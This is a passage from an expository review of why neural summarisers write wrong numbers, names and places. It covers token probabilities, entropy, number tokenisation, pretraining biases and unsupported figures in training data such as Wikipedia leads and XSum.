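On the BBC articles numbers were harder than names, and on the others names were harder. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the style of the summaries, since those for the BBC articles require a model to understand and rewrite numbers, while those for CNN and the *Daily Mail* often let it copy them. If that is right, whether quantities are the weak point depends on how much the summary has to rework them. A Wikipedia lead that adds up the populations of a place's villages would be harder to get right than one that repeats a population from the article.

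The percentages show which continuation a model ranked higher after a correct human-written beginning, so they are not error rates for finished summaries. A model writing the whole summary itself might never have mentioned the number. An article with many names also offers more chances to rank a wrong one higher, which could raise the failure rate for names even if the model handles names and numbers equally well.

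## Why a model writes the wrong number or place

When Wu and colleagues gave three summarisers the beginning of a correct summary, the models ranked a wrong name or number from the article above the right one in 20 to 43 per cent of cases. Several features of how a model predicts words could explain this, and a single wrong year may have more than one cause. Small training sets and gaps in the training summaries can make most of these problems worse.

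### A slot the sentence has to fill

Frefel noticed that German Wikipedia articles about people often open with the same pattern, "[First name] [last name] is a [location] [occupation]", and that the summarisers had learned to reproduce it. Such a pattern lets a model predict what kind of word comes next, but not which word. A model can fill some slots fairly well by always guessing the most common word. In Frefel's training set, 39 per cent of the people were German, 16 per cent American and 5 per cent Austrian, so a model that always wrote "German" would be right about two times in five without using the article. No single birth year or village is common enough for this to work.

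Suppose a model has written "Harnau is a town". Nearly every article about a town gives its location at this point, so the model gives a probability of 0.9 to continuing with "in the province of" and 0.1 to ending the sentence. For the province itself, it has these probabilities:

| Next word | Probability |
|---|---|
| Ostmark | 0.24 |
| Westmark (correct) | 0.22 |
| Nordmark | 0.14 |
| 40 other provinces, 0.01 each | 0.40 |

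The model writes "Ostmark", although it gives the other provinces a combined probability of 0.76. Ending the sentence after "town" would have avoided the error, but this had a probability of only 0.1, compared with 0.9 × 0.24 = 0.216 for the version with Ostmark. The reader can't tell how uncertain the model was, because it would have written the same sentence, "Harnau is a town in the province of Ostmark", if Ostmark had a probability of 0.99. The model is also very unlikely to write a hedge such as "probably in Ostmark", because encyclopedia leads hardly ever hedge about a town's province.

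*Don't Say What You Don't Know* (King, Shen and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument about real summaries. Of 43 BBC summaries about football clubs signing players, 88 per cent gave the player's position. A model trained on such summaries will state a position if its best guess is more probable than leaving the position out. At that rate, the guess needs only a 14 per cent chance of being right (0.12 divided by 0.88), so the model would guess even among seven equally likely positions. In one example, the reference summary said Cheltenham Town had signed "striker Brian Graham on a free transfer". The article gave neither his first name nor his position, and BART, a pretrained summariser, wrote "midfielder Scott Graham on loan".

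The calculation assumes that the rest of the sentence doesn't affect the choice, and King and colleagues acknowledge that this may not always hold. But if a model falls back on common answers, as they propose, those answers should be even more common in its output than in the training summaries. They tested this and found it was true of the positions in BART's summaries, and of frequent phrases in general.

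A stock phrase may also explain why Frefel's pointer-generator wrongly called Dieter Ehret a member of the Austrian parliament ("Abgeordneter zum Österreichischen Nationalrat"). "Abgeordneter zum" is the Austrian way to describe a member of parliament. A German state deputy is normally an "Abgeordneter im Landtag" or a "Mitglied des Landtags", and Frefel's other two models used wordings of this kind. Once the pointer-generator had written "zum", the Austrian parliament was probably by far the most likely continuation, even though the previous sentence called Ehret a German politician.

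### Whether models are uncertain where they go wrong

The usual measure of a model's uncertainty about its next word is the entropy of its probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_w P(w) \log P(w)$$

With natural logarithms, $e^H$ is the number of equally likely words that would leave the model just as uncertain. For the provinces above, $H$ is 2.79, or about 16 equally likely words. If the model instead gave Westmark a probability of 0.97 and three other provinces 0.01 each, $H$ would be 0.17, or about 1.2 words.

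If models make errors by guessing, entropy should be high where the errors begin. *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister, 2022) tested this on 500 summaries of BBC articles in which annotators had marked the unsupported words. BART's average entropy was 3.12 at the first word of an unsupported passage and 2.39 at supported words, equivalent to a choice among roughly 23 and 11 equally likely words. A Transformer without pretraining showed a smaller gap, 4.20 against 3.69. However, people wrote these summaries, so the result shows that the models were less certain where a journalist had added something. It does not directly show that they are less certain where they make their own errors.

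Van der Poel and colleagues also suspected that an uncertain model falls back on words that are common in general. Whenever the model's entropy passed a threshold, they scored each possible next word by subtracting a share of its log-probability without the article from its log-probability with the article. This penalises words that would be likely whatever the article said. One automatic measure of accuracy rose only slightly, from 0.155 to 0.167 for the plain Transformer and from 0.126 to 0.128 for BART, and another fell for both. The researchers trust the first measure more because its developers had trained it on BBC summaries. Even so, the evidence that uncertainty accompanies unsupported content is much stronger than the evidence that a preference for common words causes such content.

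Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, studied sentences that a model wrote from tables in English Wikipedia articles. They ranked the sentences by average entropy and had people judge the bottom, middle and top 5 per cent.

| Average entropy | Faithful to the table | Fluent |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Medium | 78.9% | 87.3% |
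| High | 41.3% | 46.0% |

The relationship is strong, but fluency fell almost as steeply as faithfulness, so the uncertain sentences were bad overall, not just factually.

A summariser can be nearly certain of the numbers it writes. Xu, Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Understanding Neural Abstractive Summarization Models via Uncertainty*, measured the entropy of two pretrained summarisers word by word. No word had an entropy above 0.07 in "16 felony counts" or above 0.1 in "April 3". The models were generally much more certain when they reproduced wording from the article. On CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, the median entropy was 0.95 for word pairs that occurred in the article and 2.27 for new ones. A model that copies a figure is therefore usually very sure of it, but it may have copied the wrong one, such as the population of Lind for Harnau, and low entropy would not reveal the error.

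High entropy at a name is also a poor sign of error. If a model splits its probability evenly among "town", "municipality" and "community", its entropy is high but every choice is acceptable. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, labelled 18,785 short items, such as names and dates, in 157 biographies that ChatGPT had written from memory. About 15 per cent of the items were wrong, and 36 per cent of the number words were in wrong items. The researchers used 17 open models to calculate each word's probability. With Llama 3 8B, a wrong item had a lower probability than a correct one in only 57 per cent of random pairs, where chance would give 50. A method that focused on names and other key words, and took earlier uncertainty into account, reached 78 per cent, but it often flagged correct names too.

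The result is hard to apply to summarising because ChatGPT had no article to work from, and the probabilities came from models that had not written the text.

### Unknown numbers and split numbers

Older models with a fixed vocabulary often could not represent a number. They replaced unseen numerals with the symbol for any unknown word, which *Numeracy for Language Models* (2018) writes as "UNK". If neither population figure is in the vocabulary, the encoder receives "Harnau has UNK inhabitants, of whom UNK live in the village of Lind". Only the surrounding words distinguish the two figures, and the model cannot determine which is larger. Without a copy mechanism, it can't write either figure, but it can write a different number that is in its vocabulary. A rare number that is in the vocabulary is represented only slightly better, because the model has had few examples from which to learn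 its meaning.

Current models can write any number because they build it from fragments, called tokens. Many use byte-pair encoding, which creates tokens by repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring characters. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this can split similar numbers very differently: 12345 is one token if it is common enough in the training data, while 12346 becomes "123" and "46". Several developers now split numbers by a fixed rule instead. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models give each digit its own token, while newer Llama models have a token for every number of one to three digits. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports that GPT-5 splits a string of digits into groups of three from the left, and presents evidence that Gemini 2.5 uses single digits.

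| Rule | 1342 | 8460 | 8,460 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 1 · 3 · 4 · 2 | 8 · 4 · 6 · 0 | 8 · , · 4 · 6 · 0 |
| Groups of up to three | 134 · 2 | 846 · 0 | 8 · , · 460 |

Under the second rule, all the years from 1340 to 1349 begin with the same token, so the model generates the decade first and then the last digit. The comma in 8,460 (or the full stop in the German 8.460) makes the digit groups line up with the thousands.

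When numbers are split into fragments, a model can also start one number and finish with another, an error that whole-word tokens rule out. From 8,460 and 1,210 it could produce "8,210", which an auditor would label extrinsic because the article doesn't contain that figure, although it contains both halves. Research on number splitting has mostly tested calculation and reasoning about dates, so it doesn't show how often such mixtures occur in summaries.

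The closest evidence comes from research on dates. In *Date Fragments*, Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025) tested how well models handled dates in different formats. GPT-4o and Llama 3 split 10271606, meaning 27 October 1606, into "102", "716" and "06", which don't match the month, day and year. Accuracy on uncommon dates, such as historical ones, was up to 10 percentage points lower when the dates were heavily split. Larger models recovered the date from its fragments at earlier layers of the network.

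Their results are mixed, though. Qwen2.5 7B splits dates into single digits, while OLMo 2 7B splits them much less. OLMo did far better at date arithmetic (65 per cent correct against 41), but Qwen did better at answering questions about a passage containing dates (40 per cent against 32). The second task is closer to summarising. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show whether splitting causes errors in summaries, but it gives no reason to think it does.

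A larger test also suggests that splitting dates matters little for German. In *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) evaluated 20 models on 15,000 questions in five languages. In languages with plenty of training text, such as English and German, splitting predicted accuracy less well than how regularly a model arranged the years in its internal representations. Splitting was the stronger predictor in Hausa, which has very little training text. Google's Gemma 3 splits the numbers in the German date "10. Oktober 2034" into single digits but keeps the month whole. In Hausa, it also splits the month name, "Oktoba".

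It isn't clear which way of splitting numbers is best, either. In the experiments cited in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, single-digit tokens worked better for arithmetic. In *AI-rithmetic*, GPT-5's errors in lining up digits followed the boundaries of its three-digit groups, but the models with single-digit tokens made more such errors overall. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) avoids the choice by turning any number into one token, based on the binary format in which computers store numbers. Small models trained this way learned basic arithmetic almost perfectly. Such a token would prevent mixtures like 8,210, but a model could still give 1,210 as the population of Harnau.

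### Several figures of the same kind

An article about a town may contain a dozen years and several populations. In an encoder-decoder, these figures compete for attention. If the right figure's score exceeds the score of each of $k$ rival figures by $d$, and other words play no part, the right figure gets a weight of

$$a = \frac{1}{1 + k\,e^{-d}}.$$

With $d = 2$, the right figure's weight is 0.88 with one rival, 0.60 with five and 0.27 with twenty. With twenty rivals, the right figure still has the highest score, but the others together get most of the weight. Modern models calculate attention many times, so a later step may correct an earlier one, but rivals still take weight from the right figure.

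*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) examines how current language models retrieve one item from a text that pairs many items, such as people and the things they like. The models combine the item's position in the sequence, the word it is paired with, and a direct pointer to the item. As the number of pairs grew, the models had more trouble telling the possible answers apart. Because longer texts usually contain more items, the researchers padded the shorter texts to equal length with sentences that mentioned no items. The number of items still mattered much more than the length. This suggests that an encyclopedia summariser may be more likely to make errors on a short article with many figures than on a long one with few.

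The tests by Wu and colleagues are the most direct evidence from summarising, because the wrong continuations came from the article itself. The German summary that placed a state agency in Gelsenkirchen instead of Hannover has the same problem. Unlike a guess with no support, this type of error can occur even when the article states the answer clearly.

### Associations from pretraining

What a pretrained model learned from its training text can override the article it is summarizing. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, tested this with names and nationalities. They collected the introductions of Wikipedia biographies of more than 9,000 people from 15 countries, each stating the person's nationality. Then they changed only the name, replacing it with that of someone from another country. For example, the French sprinter Antoine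 Richard became "Naoki Tsukahara" but was still "a former athlete from France" who had won French titles. BART wrote that Tsukahara "was born in Tokyo, Japan to a Japanese father and French mother".

The researchers used 400 altered biographies for each pair of countries. They counted an error when the summary gave the nationality associated with the new name instead of the one in the text. They also measured how strongly each pretrained model linked names to countries by having it complete "[Name] is a citizen of" and checking whether the right country came first.

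| Origin of the inserted name | BART: wrong summaries | PEGASUS: wrong summaries | BART: country guessed from name | PEGASUS: country guessed from name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 2.8% | 0.6% | 14% | 12% |
| Africa | 3.7% | 1.6% | 35% | 16% |
| Europe | 13.1% | 1.4% | 55% | 19% |
| Asia | 27.1% | 4.6% | 71% | 44% |

Overall, 12.9 per cent of BART's summaries had this error. The rate was 43 per cent for Japanese names in biographies of Germans. Across the countries, the error rate correlated with how well the models could predict nationality from the name alone (rank correlation of about 0.8).

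Only the name changed, so the name caused these errors. The correlation makes pretraining the likely source. To check whether the models had instead memorised the Wikipedia articles about the inserted people, Ladhak and colleagues repeated the test with names from outside Wikipedia. They found a similar pattern, with error rates of 2 per cent for French names, 4 per cent for German, 26 per cent for Chinese and 32 per cent for Vietnamese.

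A strong association between a name and a country didn't always lead to an error. PEGASUS could guess the country for 44 per cent of Asian names but made the error in under 5 per cent of summaries. It copied about eight consecutive words at a time, compared with two for BART, so it more often reproduced the nationality in the text. Training only small added modules, called adapters, cut BART's overall error rate to 6.7 per cent, with a slightly lower ROUGE score. Training only the last layer cut it to 4.6 per cent, but the summaries copied more and their ROUGE score was lower still. Asian names remained the most affected in both cases.

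The swapped names make this a harsh test, since most people with Japanese names in real biographies are Japanese. Associating names with nationalities helps with most real biographies but reduces accuracy for exceptions, such as a French writer with a Korean name. The same conflict between the text and a model's memory occurs in current large language models.

Pretraining can also bias a model towards particular digits. In many natural collections of numbers, including populations, small first digits are more common than large ones. Benford's law gives the share that begin with the digit $d$ as $\log_{10}(1 + 1/d)$, which is 30 per cent for 1 and under 5 per cent for 9. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found this pattern in a 22-terabyte collection of training text. They gave six open models arithmetic problems whose answers contained every digit equally often. Mistral 7B often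 produced the digit 1 more than 12 per cent of the time, although it made up only 10 per cent of the digits in the correct answers. In wrong answers, the first incorrect digit was even more skewed towards small values.

Shao and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to double the last number in a list that ended in 2.95, 1.81 and 8.26. It identified 1.81 as the last number, so it went wrong before doing any arithmetic. The model did this task markedly better when the correct number began with 1 or 2 than when it began with 8 or 9. A similar bias would favour Lind's 1,210 over Harnau's 8,460. They traced much of the effect to a small group of units in the later layers, and disabling some of these units corrected some of the errors. This is good evidence for a cause inside the model, but the bias is modest and the models were small, so it probably changes close decisions more often than clear ones.

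### A loss that treats every word alike

The standard training loss depends only on the probability a model gives the correct token. If the next digit in 8,460 should be 4, the loss is the same whether the model splits its probability evenly between 4 and 5 or between 4 and 9. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) describes the loss as treating numbers as unrelated categories, regardless of how close they are.

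Zausinger and colleagues proposed Number Token Loss, which adds a penalty for numerical distance from the right digit. One version squares the distance between the right digit and the average digit that the model predicts. If the right digit is 4, averages of 4.5 and 6.5 give penalties of 0.25 and 6.25. But a model that splits its probability evenly between 3 and 5 has an average of 4, so it gets no penalty even though it never writes 4. A second version averages the distances instead, which gives this model a penalty of 1. *DEL* (2026) shows that this kind of penalty amounts to lowering the probabilities of the wrong digits.

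Both works are about calculation and numerical prediction, where a small error is better than a large one. In a summary, a founding date of 1343 is as wrong as one of 1407, and if a town has 8,460 people, a reader is less likely to notice a population of 8,560 than one of 84,600. Training a model to make smaller numerical errors could therefore make its errors harder to catch. A penalty on each digit also doesn't reflect the digit's place. Changing the 8 in 8,460 to 9 adds a thousand people and changing the 0 to 1 adds one person, though both digits are off by one.

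The standard loss takes figures into account. If a model gives 19 words of a 20-word lead a probability of 0.9 each and the remaining word, a year, a probability of 0.1, the year accounts for more than half of the total loss. Training therefore pushes the model to improve on the year, but no harder than on any other equally improbable word.

### How small error rates add up

A summary of an encyclopedia article can easily contain five dates, places or quantities. If each is right with probability $p$ and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error among $n$ items is $1 - p^n$. For five items at 95 per cent accuracy each, that is $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23 per cent.

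| Accuracy per item | 3 items | 5 items | 10 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| 95% | 14% | 23% | 40% |
| 99% | 3% | 5% | 10% |

Errors often occur together in the same summary. At 95 per cent accuracy per item, if a summary's five items were always all right or all wrong, 5 per cent of summaries would contain errors, and every item in those summaries would be wrong. If no summary ever had more than one error, 25 per cent of summaries would contain one.

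Errors can cluster because the decoder uses its own output as input, so a wrong word changes the probabilities of all later words. In the ChatGPT biographies, Yeh and colleagues found error rates of 9 per cent in the first six words of a sentence, 25 per cent in the middle and 36 per cent in the last six. Early errors may have led to later ones, but the rise could also occur because sentences tend to start with a name or pronoun and give dates and places later.

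If errors are independent, a model must get each item right 99.8 per cent of the time for 99 per cent of its five-item summaries to be free of errors.

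## Training data: unsupported summaries and small sets

A summariser can learn to invent figures even when every sentence in its training data is true. This happens when a lead used as the target summary gives a population or date that is missing from the paired article text. Such pairs are hard to avoid in a corpus made from Wikipedia because editors write leads for readers who can see the whole page, including the infoboxes, tables and lists that a text-only summariser never receives.

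### How an article becomes a training pair

Wikipedia requires its featured articles, which editors select for their quality, to open with a summary of the main text. The German edition had only about 2,000 of them, too few to train a neural model, so Frefel looked for ordinary articles that resemble them. An article entered the corpus if its lead had 25 to 150 words, was at least a fortieth as long as the text it summarised, and shared enough vocabulary with that text. To measure this overlap, Frefel removed very common words such as "the", reduced the others to their stems and calculated ROUGE recall. At least 60 per cent of the lead's remaining words, and 15 per cent of its word pairs, had to occur in the article. About 240,000 of 2 million articles met these conditions. Their leads average 37 words and the articles 583.

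Leads with unsupported figures can easily pass these thresholds. An example is the Harnau lead from earlier: "Harnau is a market town in the province of Westmark, founded in 1342, with 8,460 inhabitants on 37 square kilometres." At 20 words it is slightly too short for the corpus, but the arithmetic works the same way for longer leads. Without the common words, it has 12 words and 11 word pairs. If the article gives the area only in a table, and the corpus builder deletes the table, then "37", "square" and "kilometres" have no match. The recall is still 9 out of 12 words (75 per cent) and 2 out of 11 word pairs (18 per cent), so the lead passes both tests even though its source no longer gives the area. If the population was also only in the table, the word recall drops to 58 per cent and the filter rejects the lead. The filter therefore catches leads with many unsupported words, but a single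 wrong or missing figure hardly affects the result.

The cleaning step makes such cases likely. Frefel removed tables, images, lists, source notes and all text in brackets. This is sensible for getting running prose, but an article on a town usually gives its current population and area in a box beside the text, which is a kind of table. Lists and brackets also contain figures, for example when an article lists villages with their populations in brackets.

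Frefel does not say whether the leads were also cleaned, but bracketed text, at least, was probably removed from them. A German Wikipedia biography normally opens with the person's name followed by the date of birth in brackets, and an article on a plant gives the Latin name in the same way. The reference summaries that Frefel printed for the politician Dieter Ehret and the willow have neither. If birth dates were removed from both the articles and the summaries, the models had little chance to learn to write them, which does no harm to accuracy. Deleting tables can harm accuracy, because it removes figures from the source but leaves the same figures in the text of the lead.

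The reference summary for the district of St. Ingbert may be an example. It gives the district 19 mayoral offices and 27 municipalities, but neither number appears in the part of the article that Frefel printed. The numbers could be in a passage that Frefel left out, but they would more naturally appear in a list or table of municipalities.

The SwissText data show traces of similar cleaning. In the article on the American politician Samuel Sullivan Cox, which Venzin and colleagues printed in full, the last sentence introduces a list of Cox's works, but no list follows. There are stray spaces after "Providence" and "Lima", where the name of a state or country was probably in brackets. The article also has no birth date. It places Cox's birth about nine and a half years after the War of 1812 ended, so a model could calculate the year, 1824, only if it had learned when that war ended.

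### What truncation removes

Venzin and colleagues cut their articles to 400 tokens to speed up training, as See and colleagues had done with news articles. The median article had 583 tokens, but they expected little harm, partly because the most relevant information arguably comes near the beginning. Their counts of article lengths show that between 63 and 75 per cent of the articles had more than 400 tokens. An eighth had at least 1,249, and the cut removed at least two thirds of each of these longest articles.

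The assumption about the beginning suits news stories, which put the essentials first. An encyclopedia article without its lead has no such opening. A biography usually runs from birth to death, so truncation removes the person's last years. In the article on Cox, the 400 tokens run out at around 1885, well before the sentence about his death on 10 September 1889. If a training lead for such an article mentions how or when the person died, the model is trained to produce details that are missing from its input. Truncation doesn't explain every omission, though. The model's summary left out Cox's years representing New York, even though his first terms there come before the cut.

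Current language models can process a whole article, so this problem mainly affects older systems. But someone who reuses an old corpus, or adds a length limit to save money, should compare each lead with the text the model will receive.

### Why unsupported leads teach invention

Consider only the training articles on towns that have lost their area. Suppose that in a share $u$ of them the lead gives the area anyway. For an article like this, the model has to settle on some probability $q$ of writing an area, and its average loss on that choice is

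$$L(q) = -u \log q - (1-u)\log(1-q),$$

which is smallest when $q = u$. If 60 per cent of these leads give an area, training pushes the model towards a probability of 0.6. A decoder that always takes the most probable continuation will then write an area for every town of this kind, so an omission in the source leads to invention even more often in the output than in the training data. The number itself can only come from the areas the model has seen in other leads, from what it learned in pretraining, or from some other number in the article.

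Adding more pairs of the same kind doesn't help, because $u$ stays the same. Removing the leads with unsupported areas, or cutting the area out of them, reduces $u$ to zero.

In *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, Flores and Cohan (2024) found that some human-written summaries of medical reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that collects evidence on treatments, contain the phrase "The evidence is current to" followed by a date that is not in the source. Models trained on these summaries reproduced the phrase with wrong dates.

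Flores and Cohan then tested whether cleaning the data would help. They used software to find dates, numbers, proper names and, in the medical texts, diseases that appeared in a summary but not in its source. In one version of the experiment, they dropped every training pair with such an item. They trained BART on the full data and on the cleaned data, and counted how many outputs in each case contained an unsupported item.

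| Training data | Pairs, full | Pairs, cleaned | Outputs with an unsupported item, full | Outputs with an unsupported item, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane reviews | 3,568 | 245 | 69.3% | 37.1% |
| MedEasi (simplified medical sentences) | 1,397 | 857 | 35.7% | 9.7% |
| ASSET (simplified sentences) | 20,000 | 18,229 | 17.0% | 22.3% |
| CNN/*Daily Mail* | 287,113 | 187,465 | 68.1% | 66.7% |
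| XSum (BBC) | 204,045 | 110,745 | 76.9% | 69.3% |

The model did much better on Cochrane with a fifteenth of the data. Results on ASSET got worse, and those on the two news collections barely changed. The XSum results may have stayed about the same because Flores and Cohan started every model from a version of BART already trained on XSum, so even the "cleaned" model had learned from the unsupported summaries before the experiment began.

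Removing only the unsupported sentence from a summary worked better on three of the five collections. On CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, it cut the rate to 32.0 per cent while losing fewer than 2,000 pairs. This method would suit Wikipedia, where the unsupported population figure is often in the second sentence of an otherwise good lead.

The rates are rough. The software compares names and figures as text, so it can flag a correct figure that has been rounded or reformatted, and it misses a figure from the source that is attached to the wrong thing. Flores and Cohan also report one training run per setting. Cleaning lowered ROUGE-L on the Cochrane data from 44.7 to 31.9, though part of that drop may be because the test references still contain the kind of material the model had stopped writing.

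A quicker method, loss truncation, skips the training examples with the highest loss, on the theory that unsupported content is the hardest to predict. This cut the rate from 69.3 to 42.7 per cent on the Cochrane data, but only from 76.9 to 72.6 on XSum. The method is limited because ordinary words make up most of a summary and therefore most of its loss. After one pass through the Cochrane data, the average loss was 1.59 for unsupported names and figures and 0.33 for supported ones. The gap between whole summaries with and without unsupported items was much narrower (0.65 against 0.44). Counting only the loss on names and figures lowered the Cochrane rate to 20.6 per cent, with a further large drop in ROUGE. On XSum, unsupported names and figures were no harder to predict than supported ones, so their loss could not be used to identify which examples to skip.

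### How common unsupported figures are

XSum has an unusually large number of unsupported summaries because it uses the introductory sentence of each BBC article as the summary and the rest of the article as the source. The same journalist typically writes both, and a journalist who has given the death toll in the first sentence doesn't need to repeat it. Wikipedia leads relate to the text below them in the same way, though less strictly.

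Zhao, Cohen and Webber (2020), in *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, counted quantities such as dates, numbers and sums of money in XSum. Of all the summaries, 55 per cent contain at least one quantity. In the test set, fewer than 16 per cent of the summaries have quantity tokens that also occur in the article. If the test set is typical, that is fewer than three in ten of the summaries that contain a quantity.

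Some of the others are supported, but comparing tokens misses figures that were rounded, calculated or reformatted. Still, a model trained on XSum gets very little practice taking quantities from its source. One machine summary that Zhao and colleagues printed is about a telephone fraud. The article mentions a victim who lost 5,000, but in the summary, hundreds of customers lost more than 100,000.

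The nearest figure for Wikipedia comes from WikiBio, a dataset that pairs the fact box in each biography with the opening of the article. Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019), in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, had three people judge whether each opening contained only information that one could infer from the box. By majority vote, 62 per cent of the openings they judged contained something extra. The judges often disagreed about what one can reasonably infer (their agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

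The two percentages measure different things. Zhao and colleagues counted quantities, while Dhingra and colleagues counted any additional information. In the example Dhingra and colleagues print, about the drummer Michael Dahlquist, the box has both of the dates in the reference but lacks the name of the band, Silkworm. The sources also differ, since a WikiBio model receives only the box, while Frefel's models received the article without it. In a corpus like Frefel's, unsupported population figures could easily be more common than in WikiBio, and unsupported occupations much rarer. Finding out would require sampling a few hundred leads and checking them against the cleaned, shortened source.

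Unsupported references also make it harder to choose between models. Dhingra and colleagues had people compare the output of 13 versions of a pointer-generator that differed only in settings such as beam search width. ROUGE had a correlation of −0.585 with the human preferences, so the version with the best ROUGE score would probably have been one of the worse ones. The judges were told to penalize additional information even if it was true, and they preferred the pointer-generator's sentences to the human-written references. PARENT, a measure that Dhingra and colleagues designed to compare the output with the box as well as the reference, had a correlation of 0.763 with the human preferences.

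### Facts that one can infer

Dong, Wieting and Verga (2022), in *Faithful to the Document or to the World?*, object to treating all unsupported content as noise. They argue that writers often add a fact because it follows from the article and common knowledge. For example, a BBC article reports a fire at Plasgran, a company in Wimblington. The reference summary places the fire at a plastics factory in Cambridgeshire, which helps readers who have never heard of Wimblington. A summariser incorrectly placed it in Oxfordshire.

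To see how often this happens, they looked up the names from each article in Wikidata and collected every fact linked to them. In XSum, 59.9 per cent of the places in the reference summaries were missing from the article, and 31.6 per cent of those missing places were among the linked facts. Going two or three links further added almost nothing. About two fifths of all places in the reference summaries were therefore in neither the article nor the linked facts.

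Dong and colleagues then built a system to use these facts. One model writes a summary, software blanks out the names in it, and a second model, FILM (Fact Injected Language Model), fills the blanks using a memory of facts from a knowledge base. FILM changed Oxfordshire to Cambridgeshire. Across XSum, the share of names absent from the article that matched the reference rose from 68.7 to 73.4 per cent. On a selection of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, the gain was under one point. But when the researchers blanked out names in the human-written XSum summaries, FILM did worse than an ordinary language model on summaries whose names were all in the article (67.2 against 71.2 per cent).

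A simpler approach appended linked facts about places to the article, which raised ROUGE-1 from 43.7 to 44.8. But appending random words raised it to 44.4, so most of the gain did not come from the facts.

The argument is convincing for counties but much weaker for figures, which Dong and colleagues did not study. A village stays in the same county for decades, and a single Wikidata link leads from one to the other. No chain of links leads from a village to the number of people injured in a fire there. Wikidata has populations for many towns, but often from a different year than the lead. An easier solution for a Wikipedia corpus is to keep the infobox and write its rows into the source as plain text, such as "Population: 8,460. Area: 37 square kilometres." The source then supports the lead's figures, and the model gets practice in copying them.

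### Whether small training sets are to blame

The 2019 SwissText competition supplied 100,000 article-summary pairs, about a third of what See and colleagues had for English news. Parida and Motlicek, in *Idiap Abstract Text Summarization System for German Text Summarization Task*, tried to make up for this with synthetic data. They first trained a reverse model to write articles from summaries. Then they took 100,000 German sentences from Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, treated each as a summary and had the reverse model write an article for it. They added these synthetic pairs to 90,000 real ones, for a total of 190,000. In a third setting, they used the resulting system to generate the synthetic data again.

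| Training data | Pairs | ROUGE-1, development set | ROUGE-1, test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 90,000 | 43.9 | 39.7 |
| Real and synthetic | 190,000 | 45.4 | 55.7 |
| Real and regenerated synthetic | 190,000 | 44.3 | 40.0 |

The 16-point gain on the test set is hard to believe, and the amount of training data can't explain it. Both held-out sets had 5,000 articles from the same collection, but the gain on the other one was 1.5 points. The third system had as many training pairs as the second and gained 0.4 points or less on either set. Parida and Motlicek don't explain the jump. Test articles in the training data would produce a pattern like this, but there may be another explanation.

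Parida and Motlicek note that some names and years still did not match the references, although their models could copy words from the source. Their example is the *Relandersgrund*, a Finnish lightship that was in service from 1888 to 1914 and is now a restaurant in Helsinki. The model trained only on real data produced the name "Rauma", a Norwegian owner and a construction date in the 1930s. The model with the best scores produced the right name and years, in nearly the same words as the reference, but placed the restaurant in Kotka. The third model assigned the ship to the Russian navy.

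These synthetic pairs may even train a summarizer to invent details. The reverse model generates a whole article from one sentence, and the article may not repeat the date or place in that sentence. If it doesn't, the pair adds another unsupported summary to the training data.

Larger collections of real pairs haven't solved the problem either. Frefel had 220,000 training pairs, more than twice as many as Parida and Motlicek's real ones, and the resulting models still made errors such as wrongly placing a willow in China. XSum has 204,000 pairs, and more than three quarters of the outputs in Flores and Cohan's test contained an unsupported item. Flores and Cohan's Cochrane model improved when they removed 93 per cent of its data.

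That last comparison needs some care because BART had already learned English from a huge amount of other text. A model that starts from random values and sees 245 pairs would not produce readable sentences, let alone correct ones. Size surely matters for the German models with little or no pretraining, since they had to learn both the language and how to find a founding date in an article from the same pairs. Maynez and colleagues found a six-point gain in faithfulness with pretraining, which fits this. But the evidence doesn't support the idea that another 100,000 pairs of the same quality would have fixed the figures. A proper test would be to train the same model separately on 25,000, 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 pairs with fully supported leads and count the errors per quantity each time.

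More training pairs can also do harm if their summaries are too similar. Choubey, Fabbri and colleagues (2023), in *Lexical Repetitions Lead to Rote Learning*, gave three summarisers trained on XSum an article about the congressional investigation of the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. All three wrote instead about the investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election, a phrase that occurs several times in the XSum summaries.

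To study this, they limited how often any run of four words could occur in the training summaries. A limit of 2 cut XSum from 204,000 pairs to 44,000, and a limit of 25 cut it to 136,000. As they relaxed the limit, ROUGE improved mainly on test summaries that resembled the training summaries. On the least similar ones, the model trained on 44,000 pairs scored close to the one trained on all 204,000. Relaxing the limit also lowered the share of names and figures in the output that occurred in the article. In a separate test, they changed a fact in the article and checked whether the summary changed too. Models trained on more repetitive data were more likely to write what they had learned in training instead of the changed fact.

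Three of the researchers also compared summaries of 100 recent CNN articles. The model trained on 136,000 XSum pairs invented fewer facts for 17 articles and the model trained on all pairs did so for 13, which is no real difference. The rest were ties. When they instead limited repetition in a second stage of training, where the model learns to rank its own candidate summaries, the result was 19 to 7. The pattern also did not appear in SamSum, a collection of 14,700 chat dialogues in which few phrases recur.

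Wikipedia leads are far more repetitive than chat dialogues. The phrase "is a German politician" must occur thousands of times in a corpus where a quarter of the articles are about people. Choubey and colleagues did not test an encyclopedia, but their results suggest that someone building a large training set could leave out many of the near-identical leads with little loss.

### Facts that occur only once

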